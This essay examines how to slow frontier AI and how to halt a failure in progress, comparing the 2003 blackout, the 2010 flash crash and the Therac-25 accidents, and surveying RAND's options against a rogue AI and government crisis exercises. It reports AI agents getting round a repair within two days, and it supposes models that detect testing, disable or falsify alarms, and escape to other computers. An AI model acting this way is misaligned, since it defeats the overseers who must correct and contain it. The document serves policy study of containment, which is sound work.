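In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement signed by 1,386 of them. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and progress faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

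The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but not for an immediate slowdown. Their request also shows that the July incident was far from meeting the last of the eight conditions, because even the people who wanted a slowdown had no tested way to verify one when the warning came.

The companies' main defence is that a developer that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. OpenAI said its pauses had put it at a disadvantage to competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its suggested remedy, a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, every developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model.

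OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it. It proposes perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as one measure of progress. Perplexity is easy to compute but may be a poor guide to whether a model will attack someone's servers, so OpenAI would use other tests as well. The basic idea is sound, because a developer would no longer fall behind by stopping if its rivals had to stop at the same point.

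Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may face legal risk. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a court may not accept safety as an excuse. A government rule would avoid much of this risk.

Amodei wrote that six weeks was a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up half the lead. But Lifland's estimate also counts against this defence. If research continues and dangerous capabilities arrive only days later than they otherwise would have, Anthropic has probably given up much less than half its research lead, even if its next product comes out six weeks late.

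In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether AI companies should decide the pace of development at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown might protect the leader's position. That is a good reason to have someone other than the leader write the rules, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

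Amodei argues that a successful and careful company pulls its rivals towards better practices. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to inform the companies they turned down, which he says then become more interested in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate.

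Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race, he would want companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

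Their disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligence. Lifland expects it to require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei is more hopeful about what the United States can do alone. But he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he wanted an extra year or two. Restrictions on China's access to advanced chips might lengthen the lead, and Amodei supports three bills intended to restrain China's progress. Without a longer lead or an agreement with China, even the slowdown he hopes for would probably use up the entire American lead.

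## Stopping a failure already under way: other technologies and emergency studies

Slowing development gives people time before a failure begins, but how long they have to stop one already under way depends on how fast it unfolds. Researchers have few AI failures to learn from, though investigators of other fast failures have worked out, sometimes to the minute, when it became too late to intervene.

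### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, trouble on a few power lines in northern Ohio grew within an afternoon into a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the unmet demand at 61,800 megawatts (MW) and the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Some places had no power for four days.

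When one power line on a grid fails, the others carry more load and become more likely to fail. On August 14, 2003, FirstEnergy, the utility that served the Cleveland area, began having computer failures at 14:14 and lost the alarms meant to alert its operators. From 15:05 it lost three of its main lines in less than an hour, and smaller lines began to fail. Another main line, Sammis-Star, failed at 16:05:57. NERC, the industry's reliability organisation, concluded in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* that after Sammis-Star failed, the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop with the controls then installed. Six minutes later, the grid in the Northeast had split into isolated islands.

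Operators could have contained the fault by cutting off some customers. By about 15:46 they would have had to drop at least 1,500 to 2,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron. The amount needed was rising quickly, and it may already have been too late. The task force begins its account at 12:15, so the system had been deteriorating for three and a half hours by then. A large cut might have worked during the next 20 minutes, but nothing available to operators could have contained the fault in the six minutes after that.

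FirstEnergy was in the best position to know, but it "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system", according to the task force's report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Neighbouring utilities and the regional grid coordinator had some of the missing information, and people made many phone calls while the lines were failing. They began to realise that FirstEnergy's system was in danger at around 15:46. The delay in detecting the problem had left them almost no time to act.

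Even if the operators had known earlier, they might not have cut the power. If each megawatt served as many people as it did on average across the blackout, a cut of 1,500 to 2,500 MW would have left roughly 1.2 to 2 million people without power. Counting only the number of people affected, and assuming the cut would have worked, it was worth making if the chance of the full blackout was above about 4%. But the operators would certainly have taken the blame for a small blackout, and nobody could have proved afterwards that they had prevented a large one. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff could have intervened with much less disruption, since they only had to stop a test run, but they let it continue.

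The blackout also reflected a failure to learn from earlier ones. NERC found that poor tree-trimming, poor operator training and a lack of tools for seeing the state of the system had all appeared in studies of previous large blackouts. The task force's first recommendation was to make the voluntary reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties, and Congress passed a law to do so in 2005.

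### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. A fund manager had started a computer program to sell E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

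High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then sold them aggressively for three. After that they passed contracts back and forth among themselves, because few other buyers were left. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 900. If traders swapping the same contracts raised the volume to 50,000, the target would be 4,500, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

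At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The original program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The pause therefore interrupted the reaction between the program and other traders without stopping the program itself.

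The fund manager could have stopped the program at any time in the preceding 13 minutes, but the safeguard made the difference because it didn't depend on anyone knowing what was wrong. Finding out took far longer. The two regulators' staff released their findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The pause protected only one market, and a second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a wider safeguard that the Securities and Exchange Commission approved in June. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes.

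FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if real news was driving prices down. A short pause works when a failure feeds on itself and its participants would behave sensibly if given a moment, but it does much less when they still have a good reason to continue afterwards.

### The Therac-25 accidents

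The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

The second overdose took place in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, and the manufacturer, AECL, sent an engineer. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, AECL assumed that a small position switch had briefly failed, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure or find anything wrong with the switch. AECL changed how the machine sensed the position of its turntable, which moved the right equipment into the beam. It claimed that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement in safety.

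A machine in Yakima, Washington, received the modification in September. In December it overdosed a woman, whose skin reddened in a striped pattern. Nobody acknowledged a malfunction, and she continued her treatment. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in the spring of 1986. AECL's engineers, with help from the hospital's physicist, then reproduced an overdose for the first time and traced it to the software. As a temporary fix, AECL recommended disabling a key used for editing prescriptions. In January 1987 a second patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different software fault. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought this fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident as well. If so, the fault had remained for 16 months after the September modification.

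In November 1985, AECL had a good chance to prevent the last four overdoses. On the 8th, Canada's radiation protection authority asked it to add hardware safeguards and change the software. The authority also wanted the machine to end a treatment after a malfunction instead of letting the operator continue by pressing a single key. After the Hamilton overdose, several groups recommended a device that would measure the turntable's position independently of the existing switches. It might have prevented at least some of the later overdoses even if nobody had found the software faults, because it would have detected the dangerous position whatever the cause. AECL's engineers also had reason to doubt their repair, since they had never seen the failure they thought they were fixing.

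By February 1987 the FDA had concluded that software alone could not make the Therac-25 safe. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* quotes an internal FDA memorandum stating that it was impossible to find all the ways the software might fail.

People can often stop a failure before they understand it, but restarting the system safely usually requires them to find the root cause or add a safeguard that works regardless of the cause. In the flash crash, the exchange could succeed without knowing the cause because it only had to interrupt trading for a moment. AECL had to make the Therac-25 safe for months of further use, and it failed because it didn't know the cause. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026 without finding the root cause or adding such a safeguard.

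### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

None of these older systems worked against its repair. When engineers trimmed a tree, the power line could not act to defeat the repair. The trading programs in the flash crash reacted to one another, but none tried to get round the pause in trading. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got round the July repair within two days.

Failures may also be harder to diagnose and correct with AI. Engineers could reproduce the Tyler overdose once they knew the right sequence of keystrokes, but a model that detects it is being tested may not repeat its misbehaviour. FirstEnergy's alarms failed by accident, whereas an AI system might disable alarms or falsify their output. And AECL could contact every hospital that had a Therac-25, but a developer may not know where all the copies of an escaped model are running.

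In other ways, AI is easier to stop. A company that runs its models on its own servers can halt thousands of agents without cutting off anyone's electricity, and it can often read their reasoning. These advantages disappear if a model escapes to other computers, and they shrink as hospitals, banks and governments come to depend on AI.

### Regaining control of an AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do if an AI had spread or would soon spread around the world, could survive without human maintenance and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Vermeer looked only at technical measures that might have worldwide reach and that the country could take alone and at short notice.

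| Option | Intended effect | Main costs | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Electromagnetic pulses damage computers and power systems | Enormous damage to services people need; possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield much equipment; the AI might recover from backups |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies of the AI can no longer spread or coordinate | Severe disruption of finance, public safety, industry and the military | The internet has many alternative routes, and existing copies would keep running |
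| Specialised AI tools | The tools take over computing power the AI needs, or find and delete its copies | People might lose control of the tools too | The tools don't exist yet, and limits that keep them safe might make them too weak |

The first option would need a very large number of weapons. In an illustrative calculation, Vermeer estimates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The attack would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back, and it would be hard to know beforehand whether it would.

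An internet shutdown has a similar problem. The domain name system translates names that people can remember into numerical addresses. A capable AI could use the numbers directly, so disabling this system might hinder people more than the AI. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

Vermeer considers specialised AI tools more likely to work than the other options. Their operators could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many machines. But to defeat the rogue AI, the tools might need the same independence that had made it dangerous.

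Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so prevention matters most, and that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis. These conclusions are preliminary, since nobody has tested the measures against a real AI, and they apply only to the worst cases. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he expects to be better when people know where the AI is. The point of no return might already have passed by the time anyone considered his options, so his paper is best read as an argument for acting while local measures can still work.

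Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience for cases where regaining control would be impossible, so that an AI would have fewer systems it could attack.

### Who decides that it is an emergency

To act early, someone must recognise an emergency and have the authority to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and developers had no shared way to analyse a loss of control and disagreed about the best warning signs. Governments relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking, and there was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

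Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system, write clear rules for raising the alarm and practise using them. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, track computing resources and protect employees who report dangers. The study came out in July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

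Governments have made uneven progress since then. The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that the United States has no federal plan for responding when a system becomes dangerous, despite the new rules on reporting incidents. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but no guidance on when to shut a system down.

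### What the exercises found

Governments and researchers have rehearsed several AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

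The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one or a more routine problem. They couldn't assess the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer told them. They also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

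In the second round, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials lost whatever influence they had gained by funding the first company, and international negotiations were too slow to help. But both rounds concerned people misusing AI, so the exercises tested how governments make decisions in a crisis, not whether they could regain control of an AI acting on its own.

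An earlier exercise came closer to that situation. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, published in October 2025, participants played the American president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. At first they did not know who was responsible, but about a week later in game time they learned that uncontrolled AI agents, with no known motive, were spreading through the world's computers. RAND ran the exercise four times. Participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could decide how to deal with other countries. They also needed a response plan, and the means to carry it out, to be in place before the crisis began.

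The source of an attack could be even harder to identify if a real loss of control coincided with a conflict between states. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, and then signs of foreign interference. Each could be mistaken for the other, and a government that guessed wrong might retaliate against an innocent country.

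Exercises help find missing plans and disagreements about who is in charge. They are weak evidence about how well a response would work, because the designers decide what information participants get and how the simulated AI behaves.

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely such event is a cyberattack that cuts off access to banking, the internet or even power and water. The reported aim is to prepare for a public and political revolt, which is a different task from stopping the attack.

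### What people have to prepare beforehand

Nobody can plan a detailed repair for an unknown fault, and investigators will always have to work out some of what happened during the crisis. But people can decide beforehand who may stop a system, what evidence is enough to stop it, and what conditions must be met before it restarts. They can also install safeguards that respond to a dangerous state, which the exchange did but AECL did not.

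These safeguards need realistic tests. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September 2026. Responders also need ways to reach one another if the internet is down, and they need to practise with the people who operate power stations, networks and data centres, who would have to carry out a minister's order to disconnect.

Governments need years for other preparations, such as training independent experts and surveying their infrastructure. Vermeer thinks a prompt physical shutdown of the internet would require significant restructuring, and it would also need almost every country to agree. If a government has never discussed such measures with its rivals, they are unlikely to believe its explanation during an attack.

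Hospitals, banks and utilities would also need to be able to work for a while without AI. If they can't, stopping a dangerous system may cause so much disruption that officials wait until they are certain of the danger. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that countries have to raise the alarm while containment is still possible. The evidence will often be incomplete at that stage, so any threshold low enough to be useful will sometimes lead people to shut down a safe system.
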